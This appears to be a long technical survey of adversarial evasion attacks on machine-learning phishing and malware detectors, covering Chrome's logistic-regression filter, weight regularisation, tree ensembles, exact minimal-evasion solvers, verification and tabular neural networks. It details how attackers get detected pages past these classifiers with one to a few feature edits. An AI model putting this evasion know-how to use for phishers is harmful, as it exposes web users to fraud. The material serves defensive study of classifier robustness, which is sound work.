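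The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew all the weights and could set features to 0 or 1, starting with the most heavily weighted. Changing a single feature was enough to evade the HTML classifier. Four of the 11 features, which compare titles, links, style sheets and images, held most of the weight. The constant was generally positive and the weights negative, so the model classified a page as phishing unless the page resembled the home page closely enough, and a strong resemblance on one feature could outweigh everything else.

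These edits changed feature values directly, and Corona and colleagues point out that some may be impossible on a working page. To give the link feature its most benign value, a phisher would have to use exactly the same links as the home page, which could ruin the scam. Even so, the result shows how much the model relied on a few features.

Instead of repairing the linear model, they added a second classifier that compares screenshots of the two pages. On its own, it caught more than 80% of phishing pages at a false positive rate of 1%. An ordinary trained combination of the two classifiers gave more weight to the more accurate HTML classifier, so under attack its detection rate collapsed along with that classifier's. Two other combinations stayed above 70%. One took the higher of the two scores. The other was trained on data in which 30% of the examples simulated an attack on the HTML score,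 and it was slightly less accurate on unaltered pages. The attacks left the screenshots unchanged, on the reasoning that a visibly altered page fools fewer victims.

### The filter in Google Chrome

Google Chrome's phishing filter used logistic regression and was installed on more than a billion people's computers. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2016) studied the copy that came with the browser and fully recovered 1,807 of its 2,130 scoring rules. Each rule has a weight, and nearly all the rules depend on one to four features of the page, whose values the filter multiplies together. The model is therefore linear in the rules but not in the features. One feature can belong to several rules, so a single edit may switch several weights on or off.

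The researchers altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 passed Chrome's local filter. For many of them, adding one feature typical of legitimate pages was enough. When the researchers removed suspicious features instead, they needed to remove at most five. One imitation of a bank's login page started with a score of 0.9986, which corresponds to a total of about 6.6 before conversion to a score. Adding six features lowered the score to 0.2784, a total of about -1.0, so each feature moved the total by about 1.25 on average. Chrome had Google's servers examine a page only if its score was at least 0.5, so pages that passed the local filter avoided that check.

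In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied the filter again with a larger set of pages and published the distribution of its weights. About 72% of the rules had weights below 2 in absolute value, about 10% had weights of 3 or more, and eight had weights above 6. A page with a score of 0.9 has a total of only 2.2, so one heavily weighted rule can determine how the filter classifies it.

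The filter flagged 305 of 3,000 phishing sites, and the researchers attacked those without changing how the pages looked or worked. They tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker who knew the rules and their weights needed to change 1.65 features on average for pages that scored between 0.9 and 1, and about one for pages that scored lower. The averages rose to between 4 and 7 for an attacker who knew the rules and saw the score after each attempt but did not know the weights. One page with a score of 1 needed 5 changes with the weights and 14 without them. An attacker who saw only the score succeeded too, although seven of the pages took more than 500 extra steps each.

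The smallest edits were also the most specific to Chrome. Lei and colleagues tested the altered versions of 32 pages on Bitdefender's commercial detector, whose workings are not public. It caught all 32 pages altered by the best-informed attacker, but only 6 of the 32 altered by the attacker who saw only scores. The second attacker had made more changes, and they were less tailored to Chrome's weights. With so few pages this is only suggestive, but it fits the formula, because an edit aimed at one model's most heavily weighted features may not change the features another model relies on.

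Removing some rules made the model slightly harder to evade. In Chrome's model, the features of one rule sometimes included all those of another, so an attacker who added the features of the first also triggered the second. When the researchers switched off overlapping rules among those that lower the score, the attack on high-scoring test pages took about 3,000 steps instead of 1,300. For pages just above the cutoff, it made almost no difference. Switching off the rules did not change the classification of any of the 305 phishing pages or 15,000 legitimate ones. The researchers did not retrain the model, which might have shifted the weight elsewhere.

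Google has since added other checks. Chromium Blog's *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (2021) describes how Chrome compares a page's colours with those of phishing sites. Miao, Feng and colleagues report in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) that Chrome was by then also running a convolutional network on a small screenshot of each page, alongside the logistic regression. The weakness that Liang and colleagues had found still worked against the older model. The new network did no better against an attacker who had a copy of it. It had caught 135 of the test pages, but missed all of them after the researchers altered them. Two simple defences restored detection of most of these pages. More recently, heise online's *Fraud protection* reports that Chrome's enhanced protection mode has begun to use Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the user's own device.

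The Chrome studies show that an attacker who has studied a linear model can evade it with very few changes, often to a single feature. This doesn't prove that logistic regression is unusually fragile, because a deep network that attackers could also examine at leisure failed just as completely.

### Evening out the weights

Ordinary training gives large weights to the features that best separate the training examples. Most training programs also add a penalty on the weights, called regularisation, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. The usual penalty is on the sum of the squared weights. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values sets many weights to zero, which makes the model fast and easy to interpret. Penalising only the largest weight makes the weights more even.

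Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* how to choose a penalty on a linear model's weights. They draw on a proof that, for a support vector machine, adding a penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker who can corrupt the examples up to a fixed limit. The right penalty is the dual of the norm that measures the attacker's changes. If the limit is on the total amount of change, the penalty should apply to the largest weight. In their tests on spam and malicious PDF files, the model with this penalty lost detection most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

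They also measured evenness as the average size of the weights divided by the largest. The uneven model above scores 0.4 and the even one scores 1. But the measure did not always predict which model was safer. On the PDF files, one model had less even weights than a standard support vector machine but resisted evasion better. The attacker in that test could only add content, so the weights for changes that required removing it were irrelevant.

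The most detailed test concerns Android malware. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues started with Drebin, a linear detector that records whether an app contains certain items, such as a request for permission to send text messages. They kept 10,000 of these yes-or-no features and trained a second version that capped the size of each weight. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard model and 0.5 in the capped one.

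The attacker knew all the weights and changed the heaviest features first. At a false positive rate of 1%, the standard model's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while the capped model's fell that far only after 15. The researchers call this an improvement of about ten times, though 15 is only 7.5 times two. The cap also slightly lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware.

A third model caught more than 96% of unaltered malware, even more than the standard model. It averaged 50 linear models, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half the features. An average of weighted totals is itself a weighted total, so the result was still a single linear model, but its largest weight was only about 1. Spreading the weights somewhat more evenly therefore did not reduce accuracy, but the capped model was clearly harder to evade than this one.

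These attacks were feature edits, but Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded both the standard and the capped version with edits to real apps.

### The limits of regularisation

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* restates the known result that, when a linear model can separate the training examples perfectly, the most robust linear classifier is the one with the smallest norm among those that keep every example at least a fixed amount on the correct side. This classifier is the best that regularisation can achieve, and it puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest training example.

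But that distance has a ceiling. Take the average phishing row and the average benign row. Whatever the weights, the model's totals for these two rows can differ by at most ‖w‖* times the cost of changing one row into the other. Dividing by ‖w‖* turns totals into distances. The average distance of phishing pages from the boundary, plus the average distance of benign pages on the other side, therefore cannot exceed the cost of turning the average phishing row into the average benign one. (Misclassified pages count as negative distances.)

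Suppose the two classes' average rows differ by 0.2 on each of 57 features, or 11.4 units in all. If both averages are equally far from the boundary, the average phishing page is at most 5.7 units from it, or about three cleared features. Equal weights with the right signs achieve this maximum distance, but they also give weak clues the same influence as strong ones, which can reduce accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves similar limits and shows that on some tasks a linear classifier can be accurate but not robust.

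Relying only on features that attackers cannot remove can also reduce detection of malware that hasn't been altered to evade the model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues trained one version of their capped model only on the part of an app that declares its permissions and components, which an attacker can add to but not safely remove. This version detected significantly less unaltered malware than the other models.

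They also tried an attacker who did not know the weights and changed malware one feature at a time to resemble benign apps. This took more changes, but eventually the malware and benign apps had nearly the same feature values, and no classifier, linear or not, can tell them apart at that point. Before then, a tree ensemble can avoid the limit on linear models, because the effect of clearing one feature may depend on the values of the others.

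## Tree ensembles: thresholds, votes and attacks built for trees

In a decision tree, unlike in a linear model, the effect of clearing a feature depends on the page's other features. The same edit may flip the tree's vote on one page and change nothing on another. An edit can fail to change a forest's prediction because it moves no feature across a threshold, or because it flips too few trees' votes to change the majority. How much this protects the forest depends on how far the trees rely on the same features and on whether the attacker uses a method suited to trees.

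### Changes that cross no threshold

If an edit leaves a feature on the same side of every threshold in the trees, the page reaches the same leaf in every tree and its score doesn't change. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) builds its analysis on this fact. A forest's K different thresholds for a feature divide the feature's range into K + 1 intervals, and the forest treats all values in an interval alike.

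On coarse web-page features, the extractor provides most of this protection, whichever classifier follows it. A forest can add a little. If it splits B only at -0.5, lowering B from +1 to 0 has no effect, whereas in logistic regression it has half the effect of lowering B to -1. But if the forest splits B only at 0.5, lowering B to 0 has the same effect as lowering it to -1.

Thresholds can therefore help an attacker too, especially on finely graded features. Suppose a page has a page-rank value of 0.32 and a tree's threshold is 0.31. Lowering the value by just over 0.01 has the same effect on that test as lowering it to -1.

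### Two small forests

The invented page has the row (+1, +1, +1, -1, +1). Each of two example forests has three trees and flags a page when at least two of those trees vote for phishing.

In the separate forest, tree 1 votes for phishing if B is +1, tree 2 if C is +1, and tree 3 if A and E are both +1. The overlapping forest is the same except that its tree 2 votes for phishing only if B and C are both +1.

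| Edit | Separate forest: phishing votes | Overlapping forest: phishing votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Clear A | 2 | 2 |
| Clear B | 2 | 1 |
| Clear C | 2 | 2 |
| Clear B and C | 1 | 1 |
| Clear A and E | 2 | 2 |

Clearing B flips only tree 1 in the separate forest, so two votes remain and the attacker needs a second edit. In the overlapping forest, the same edit flips trees 1 and 2, and the page passes. Both forests give the unedited page the highest possible score, so you can't tell from that score which forest takes more edits to evade.

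An attacker who clears one of the four suspicious features at random never evades the separate forest and evades the overlapping one a quarter of the time. With two random edits, the difference disappears, because five of the six possible pairs evade either forest. Only the pair A and E fails, because both edits affect only tree 3.

A tree's resistance to evasion also depends on the kind of rule it learns. Tree 3 votes for phishing only when A and E are both suspicious, so an attacker can change its vote by shortening the address, without acquiring an older domain. If either feature were enough for a phishing vote, the attacker would have to make both look benign, including domain age, which is slow to change. That rule would also flag more benign pages, such as those on new domains. Ordinary training selects whichever rule fits the data better, regardless of how easily an attacker could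 change each feature.

### Keeping the trees apart

*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) extends the idea behind the separate forest to guarantee that a majority of trees will be unaffected when an attacker changes up to b features. The method divides the features into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each group. The attacker can then affect at most b trees, which leaves at least b + 1 unchanged. The separate forest is an example with b = 1.

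The guarantee limits only how many trees the attacker can affect, so the untouched trees still have to classify the page correctly. If one of three trees already misses a page, the attacker can evade the forest by changing one more tree's vote. Dividing the features among the trees also gives each tree less information. Protecting Yuan and colleagues' 57 features against two changes would take five trees with 11 or 12 features each, and a tree with only weak features would make many mistakes.

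*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes "large-spread" forests, in which trees can share a feature if their thresholds for it are far enough apart. If an attacker can change the feature by at most k, any two trees' thresholds must be more than 2k apart, so that no page's value is within k of both. The training program grows an ordinary forest and then prunes it until it meets this condition. On four public datasets, the resulting forests resisted evasion better than ordinary ones but were somewhat less accurate on unaltered data.

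They also show that fragile trees can make a robust ensemble even when their thresholds are close. In their example, a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can move it by 2. One tree changes its vote if the value falls to 10, and another if it rises above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can change either of the first two votes, but no single value changes both, so at least two of the three votes are always correct.

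Phishing detectors will seldom benefit from this kind of conflict. Most trees that test the share of outside objects treat a smaller share as more benign, so clearing the feature tends to push all their votes in the same direction. A defender also can't space out the thresholds on coarse features. Clearing a feature moves it by 2, so thresholds in different trees would have to be more than 4 apart, but the range from -1 to +1 is only 2 wide. A large-spread forest on these features is therefore one whose trees share none of them.

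Ordinary forests do not meet that condition, because random selection of features during training still lets any tree use a strong feature somewhere. A tree ten tests deep, the limit in the forests that Allagan and colleagues attacked, can contain up to 1,023 tests.

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that successful attacks on a tree ensemble keep changing the same few features. They generated 10,000 evading inputs on each of two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of web spam. Fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the evading inputs. The attack minimised only the largest change to any single feature, so it could have changed many more features without penalty. Trying the frequently changed features first made the attacks 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster.

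A forest of 100 trees may therefore have far fewer than 100 independent votes. An attacker who has evaded the forest with a few pages has learned which features to change on the next one.

### No slope to follow

Many attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which is the slope of the model's score with respect to each feature. They repeatedly calculate the slope and make the small change that lowers the score fastest. A tree ensemble's score is flat between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gives these attacks no direction to follow. An experimenter who tried only such attacks would conclude that the overlapping forest was robust, although clearing B defeats it.

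When features are coarse, an attacker with a copy of the forest can try combinations of changes instead of using gradients. With 57 features, there are 57 ways to clear one, 1,596 ways to clear two and 29,260 ways to clear three, and a computer can quickly try them all.

An attacker can also use the slopes of another model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested such transfer attacks on pictures of handwritten digits, using each pixel's brightness as a feature. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture. A sixth classifier took a vote among these five. They then altered pictures to make one model misclassify them and tested all six on the altered pictures.

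The decision tree was the most vulnerable target. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered pictures, depending on which model the researchers used to make them, while the deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The tree misclassified 87.42% of the pictures made to mislead logistic regression. Its lack of a gradient did not protect it, because the attack used the gradient of logistic regression.

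Papernot and colleagues also attacked the tree directly. Their program starts at the leaf that a picture reaches, looks for a nearby leaf with a different label, and changes only the pixels tested on the path between them. The total change averaged 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. This difference makes the transfer rates harder to compare, because smaller changes are less likely to mislead other models, and a low rate may therefore reflect a small change rather than a resistant target.

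A single tree lacks a forest's main defence, the vote. A vote of five models did better than the tree, misclassifying at most 44.14% of the altered pictures. That rate was for pictures made against logistic regression. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the same pictures. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the combination was not resilient, but its error rate was about half that of its two weak members. A forest might gain less from voting, because its trees are much more alike than the five models, which included a deep network.

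The tree was hard to copy. The researchers trained substitute deep networks by submitting pictures to each model and recording the labels it returned. After ten rounds, the substitutes agreed with most of the models on about 77% to 83% of test pictures, but with the tree on only about 48%. Logistic regression substitutes matched the tree even less often. This could hamper an attacker who has no training data. But the pictures that misled the tree most of the time came from models trained on the same digits, not from copies of the tree.

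### Better attacks give lower estimates

Attackers who see only the class a model predicts can use general methods that start with an input the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) explains why these methods often get stuck on trees. The boundary between the classes is jagged, and from many points on it every small step either moves the input further from the original or makes the model classify it correctly again.

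One attack built for tree ensembles needs a copy of the ensemble. It represents an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. At each step it replaces one leaf, choosing the replacement that brings the input closest to the original while keeping it misclassified. It can therefore cross flat regions that would stop an attack made of small steps.

Researchers compared several attacks on a boosted-tree model that recognises handwritten digits, measuring the size of each attack's change to an image by the largest change to any single pixel.

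| Attack | Change found, relative to the smallest possible | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues | 1 | 375 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube, a random search designed for trees | 4 | 4.42 |
| HSJA, a general attack | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT, a general attack | 13.93 | 3.7 |

An experimenter who relied on SignOPT would have overestimated this model's robustness by a factor of almost 14. Comparisons between forests and networks can be wrong for the same reason. If the attack works well only on networks, the forest will look more robust even if it is easy to evade.

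Some of the difficulty is real, though, for an attacker who changes one feature at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested such a search on the digits, and its average change in straight-line distance was 0.229, compared with 0.081 for a search that could change several features together to reach a new leaf. The figures were 0.181 and 0.080 on a set of clothing pictures, and 0.011 and 0.008 on a physics dataset.

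An attacker can reach some leaves only by changing several features at once. In the variant of tree 3 that votes for phishing when either A or E is suspicious, clearing A alone doesn't change the vote. A phisher who watches the score therefore sees no progress and may undo a useful edit. An attacker who can inspect the tree would change both features.

### Computing the smallest change

Kantchelian and colleagues found a way to calculate the smallest evading change exactly. They express the attack as an integer program, in which a solver chooses values for a set of variables, some of them restricted to whole numbers, to make a total as small as possible while satisfying linear constraints. Some variables record whether each test in the forest is true, and others record which leaf the altered input reaches in each tree. The constraints ensure that

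- the answers agree with one another, so that a value below 0.15 also counts as below 0.30
- the input reaches exactly one leaf per tree, and that leaf fits the answers
- the leaves together give the wrong verdict.

The solver minimises the total size of the change. Every value within an interval has the same effect on the forest, so the solver needs to consider only the edge of each interval nearest the original value.

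For the separate forest, a simplified version fits on a few lines. Let a, b, c and e be 1 if the attacker clears that feature and 0 otherwise, and let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be 1 for each tree that still votes for phishing. The solver minimises a + b + c + e subject to

t₁ ≥ 1 - b, t₂ ≥ 1 - c, t₃ ≥ 1 - a - e, and t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≤ 1.

The smallest total is 2. The overlapping forest has t₂ ≥ 1 - b - c instead, and setting b to 1 satisfies every constraint with a total of 1.

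The method can weight each feature differently, so that changing the domain's age counts as a larger change than changing the HTML. It can also include rules about which values can occur together. An experimenter could use such a rule to exclude the contradictory pair of object counts described in the first section.

Solving such a program can take a very long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input gets a given verdict from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into trees. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x is true or y is false or z is true". Each clause becomes one tree. With 13 clauses, a tree contributes -13 if its clause is false and +1 otherwise. A single false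 clause outweighs the other 12 trees, so the sum is positive only if all 13 clauses are true.

This result should do little to reassure a defender. It concerns the hardest possible ensembles, while a phisher faces one particular forest and needs only a practical edit, not the smallest one. For their ordinary forest and boosted trees, the researchers found the smallest evading edit for every picture they tested.

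### A ranking with the trees at the bottom

They compared seven models on telling a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 6 in pictures of 784 pixels. The models trained on 11,876 pictures, and the researchers attacked 100 test pictures that every model had classified correctly. They used the exact method on five of the models. They had no exact method for the other two, so they used the best change a search could find.

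| Model | Test error | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, penalty on absolute weights | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, penalty on squared weights | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | best found |
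| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | best found |

The researchers measured the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest change to one pixel. The random forest and the boosted trees were the easiest to evade on all four measures. The kernel support vector machine, which classifies a picture by its similarity to selected training pictures, seemed the hardest. The network and the groups of linear classifiers were about equally hard to evade.

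Logistic regression made at least six times as many mistakes as the trees on unaltered pictures, but evading it took larger changes. The version with the penalty on absolute weights was much easier to evade than the other because it concentrated its weight on fewer pixels, which agrees with the previous section's analysis of uneven weights.

The comparison between the trees and logistic regression is sound, since both have exact results. The comparison with the neural network is less certain because a search may miss the smallest change that fools it, so the network could be more fragile than it appeared. The researchers also tuned all the models on the test images, which matters less here because they were comparing robustness rather than accuracy.

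Pixel brightness varies smoothly, so a tiny change can cross a threshold. That may explain why the trees did badly when the researchers measured the total change, but not why an attacker also needed to alter fewer pixels. The number of pixels altered is the measure that matters most for web pages. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that for yes-or-no features, the total change is the number of features changed, and the largest change is always 1.

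Digits differ from web pages, however, because a linear model can spread its weight over hundreds of pixels that carry similar information, while a phishing detector may have only a few strong features. The attackers in the digit experiment also knew every detail of the models, whereas blind attackers in Apruzzese and colleagues' tests usually hurt logistic regression more than the forest. The digit experiment disproves any general rule that forests resist evasion better, but it doesn't show which model is safer on a particular set of web-page features.

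### Training trees to resist

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted trees. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 pixels in every training picture to mislead the current model as badly as possible, then added the altered pictures to the training data with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered pictures. It needed deeper trees, with six tests instead of four, but its error on unaltered pictures fell from 0.25% to 0.20%.

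An attacker had to change more pixels to evade the hardened model than to evade even the kernel support vector machine. But on the other three measures, the hardened model was easier to evade than the original boosted trees. The training had made it more resistant to a few large changes but more sensitive to many small ones, which might suit a phishing detector with coarse features. The apparent gain could be too high, however, because the solver had not finished after a day on the hardened model. The reported result uses the best evading change the solver found in an hour, and a smaller one may exist.

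Later methods build robustness into the choice of each test. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the classes. Robust training also accounts for an attacker pushing nearby examples to the wrong side, so it tends to pick a threshold with few examples close to it. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared this approach with robust forms of boosting and with adding random noise to the training data. It used six datasets, including ones on malware and payment fraud, and measured the size of an attack by the largest change to any feature. Two kinds of forest with robust tests, Groot and Robust RF, gave the best accuracy under attack for the training time they took.

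These methods would need a different attacker model for coarse web-page features. An attacker who can change each feature by less than 1 cannot move it from one recorded value to the next, while an attacker who can change each feature by up to 2 can set them all to any value. A useful limit for phishing would be on the number of edits or their total price.

Gerlach and colleagues also tested how a forest's size affects its fragility. They varied the depth from 3 to 9 tests and the number of trees from 5 to 125, and measured how large a change was needed to evade an ordinary forest on about 10% of the examples it had classified correctly. On three of the four datasets the paper describes in detail, smaller changes seemed to be enough to evade deeper forests. On the fourth, which was small, depth made no clear difference. Adding trees had little or no effect once there were enough of them,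 as one would expect if the extra trees mostly reuse the same features.

### Proving that no edit works

The weighted total of the edits in a successful attack is an upper bound on the minimal evasion cost, the lowest such total that gets a detected page past the model. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. That requires verification, which proves that no change within a given limit can alter the verdict.

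It is easy to check whether a single tree can be evaded on a given page. A program calculates how much the page would have to change to reach each leaf with the wrong label. If even the nearest such leaf is beyond the limit, the tree is safe on that page. In an ordinary forest, the program must also check which leaves in different trees the same page can reach at once, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

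Large-spread forests avoid this difficulty. The smallest changes that fool different trees never interfere with each other, so a program can find each one separately and combine the results. Calzavara and colleagues verified their forests in seconds on ordinary hardware. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that this method assumes every tree casts one whole vote. The method therefore does not directly cover forests that average probabilities, or boosted trees, where some leaves count for more than others.

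Gerlach and colleagues verified ordinary forests with the integer program from Kantchelian and colleagues. Verification time rose steeply with both the depth and the number of trees. Robust training did not solve this problem, because the methods that performed best for their training time typically produced models that were slow to verify. Even so, the researchers consider exact verification generally feasible for tree ensembles, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks, so a defender who chooses a forest has a better chance of finding out exactly how fragile it is.

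### Glitches

A forest's classification can also flip and then flip back as a single feature rises. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. For example, a detector could flag pages with page-rank values of 0.20 and 0.22 but pass an otherwise identical page at 0.21. This can happen if one tree switches to a benign vote just above 0.20 and another switches to a phishing vote just above 0.21.

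Their definition takes three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ only in one feature, with x in the middle. The model's score f(x) must be higher than both neighbouring scores or lower than both. The magnitude of the glitch is

min(|f(x) - f(x⁻)|, |f(x) - f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ - x⁻),

the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs. If a model's score can change by at most L per unit of input, no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2, since the shorter of the two steps covers at most half the distance. Tree ensembles have no such limit because their scores jump.

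The researchers found glitches in almost every published model they examined. They trained boosted trees to judge from images of cells whether a breast lump is malignant. As one measure of deformity in the cell outlines rose through a tiny range, the predicted risk fell sharply and then rose again, although greater deformity usually points to cancer. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. Finding glitches is NP-complete even when trees are only four tests deep, but the researchers' program could usually search ensembles of up to 1,000 trees in about an hour and a half.

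In another published model, they looked at 258 places where a small change near a test example altered the verdict. They checked whether nearby training examples had different labels, which would justify a boundary there. In 86 places there were no nearby pairs to compare. Only 35 of the other 172 had a pair with different labels, so most of the boundaries they could check had no visible basis in the data.

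A glitch may let a phisher get past the detector with only a tiny change to a finely graded feature. It can also cause a change that should look more benign to raise the score. On a coarse feature such as B, a glitch might mean that the forest passes a page at 0 but flags it at both -1 and +1, so an attacker who cleared the feature completely would do worse than one who stopped halfway.

A defender can rule out glitches by using a model whose score moves in only one direction as each feature rises. Logistic regression has this property, but attackers who knew its weights still evaded it by changing one or two features.

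## Neural networks on tables of features

Unlike a random forest, a neural network has a gradient that an attacker with a copy of the model can follow to evade it. Gradient-based attacks work very well on image classifiers. A row of web-page features has far fewer values than an image, and those values are coarser, so explanations for the fragility of image classifiers may not apply to phishing detectors.

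### Many small changes

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a network's total, before the final conversion to a score, changes by 0.05 on average per unit of input. An attacker who moves every input by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5,

which turns a score of 0.80 into 0.46. With 57 inputs the same calculation gives a shift of about 0.03, and the score hardly moves. This comparison is a little unfair, because a model with few inputs generally needs steeper slopes to separate the classes. But even if the slopes were ten times as steep, the score would only fall to 0.75.

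Most web-page features are too coarse for such tiny changes. The calculation is also the same for logistic regression with the same slopes, so it gives no reason to expect a network to lose more than a linear model.

### Steep responses

A more complex model might respond more steeply to its inputs. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measured this using the loss, a number that grows as a model's answer gets worse. If g lists the slope of the loss for each feature, a small edit of size ε can raise the loss by at most about

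ε × ‖g‖*,

where ‖g‖* is the dual norm from the section on linear models.

They trained a more complex and a less complex version of each of five kinds of model to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The less complex neural network had a penalty on large weights. In all five kinds, the less complex version had smaller slopes and made fewer mistakes under attack. The p-values were all below 0.01. With ten repetitions, the test they used gives a p-value that low only if the difference went the same way in all ten, since nine out of ten would give 0.02.

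This is a good reason to regularise a network, but it doesn't mean that networks have steeper slopes or are easier to evade than other models. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing slopes across different kinds of model. Their more complex logistic regression had the steepest slopes but wasn't the easiest model to evade, and nonlinear models tended to resist evasion better than linear ones.

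Slopes are also a poor guide to the effect of large steps. Suppose one unit of a network computes B + C - 1 and outputs 0 if the result is negative. On the invented page, B and C are both +1, so the unit outputs 1. Its slope for B is 1, which predicts that clearing B, from +1 to -1, would lower the output by 2. The output falls by only 1, because it cannot go below 0.

The same experiments include random forests, but only as targets of transfer attacks. On the digits, small changes computed on other models easily fooled the forests. One tree split on whether a pixel's brightness was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack had a limit on straight-line distance, so it changed nearly every pixel slightly and probably crossed a threshold on every path through a tree.

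On Android malware, the attacker could add up to 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to an app, and the forests were much more robust. An attack that changes so few features is unlikely to affect every tree. Phishers' edits are more like these changes than like the changes to the digits. But the forests withstood only attacks designed for other models, not attacks designed for trees.

An attacker without a copy of the target does best by computing the attack on a simple substitute model. When the attacker's changes are limited by straight-line distance, the fraction of the largest possible increase in loss that a transferred attack achieves is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. Strongly regularised models had steadier gradients that aligned better with those of other models. Attacks computed on them transferred better on average, even when the substitute had only a fifth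 of the training data. An attacker can therefore start with logistic regression as the substitute when trying to evade a network.

### Features in an arbitrary order

Convolution suits images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but the order of web-page features is arbitrary. To show how the order can matter, the table gives the largest output on the invented page from the first section's filter, which has weights (1, 1, 1).

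| Order of the features | No edit | Clear A | Clear E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A, D, B, E, C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

For the same page and filter, shortening the address lowers the result in the first order, and an older domain makes no difference. In the second order, these effects are swapped.

Training would produce different filters for each feature order, and a real network has many filters and later layers that can combine distant features. A bad order might reduce accuracy without making the network easier to evade, or it might have neither effect. An experimenter could test this by training the same network on several random orders and attacking each version.

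Each first-layer unit in a fully connected network has a separate weight for every feature, so the order of the features makes no difference. These networks also lose much of their accuracy on phishing tables when attacked, so convolution can't be the only cause of the loss.

### Networks and trees on phishing tables

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained a small fully connected network, a random forest and boosted trees on 10,000 examples with 48 features. They averaged each model's accuracy over attacks of increasing size, up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The network's accuracy was 85.7% before any attack and averaged 61.0% under a single-step gradient attack. It averaged 72.5% under a ten-step version, which should be the stronger attack. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by only 0.1,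 so the attack could not reach the larger limits.

The boosted trees averaged 98.0% under an attack that estimates slopes, which trees lack, and 36.2% under one that tries random changes. The network's 61.0% is higher than the trees' 36.2%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the models faced different attacks, and the attacks on the network were not thorough. Those attacks also moved two- and three-valued features by fractions of a step, which editing a page cannot do.

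Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They attacked nine models on a phishing table from the public benchmark that Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) describe in *TabularBench*. The table has 11,430 addresses, half of them phishing, and 63 features. The attacker must obey fourteen rules about how the features relate to one another.

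The attack first follows the model's gradient, with a penalty for breaking rules. If that fails, it runs a genetic search, which keeps a population of altered rows and favours those that the model scores as most benign, that differ least from the original and that break the fewest rules. The attack uses only the genetic search on tree models.

Five of the nine models are deep networks designed for tables. Two more, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models pretrained on many synthetic tables. To classify a row from a new table, they take it as input along with labelled rows from that table, without updating their weights.

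The next table gives detection rates in percent. The false positive rates are estimates from another accuracy measure in the study, the Matthews correlation coefficient. This coefficient is close to the detection rate minus the false positive rate when the classes are equally large and the two kinds of error are similarly common. The last column gives the lowest detection rate under attacks computed on any of the other eight models.

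| Model | No attack | False positives (estimate) | Direct attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG (network) | 93.3 | 9.4 | 56.9 | 81.3 |
| Random forest | 95.9 | 5.6 | 48.3 | 76.3 |
| VIME (network) | 92.5 | 6.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
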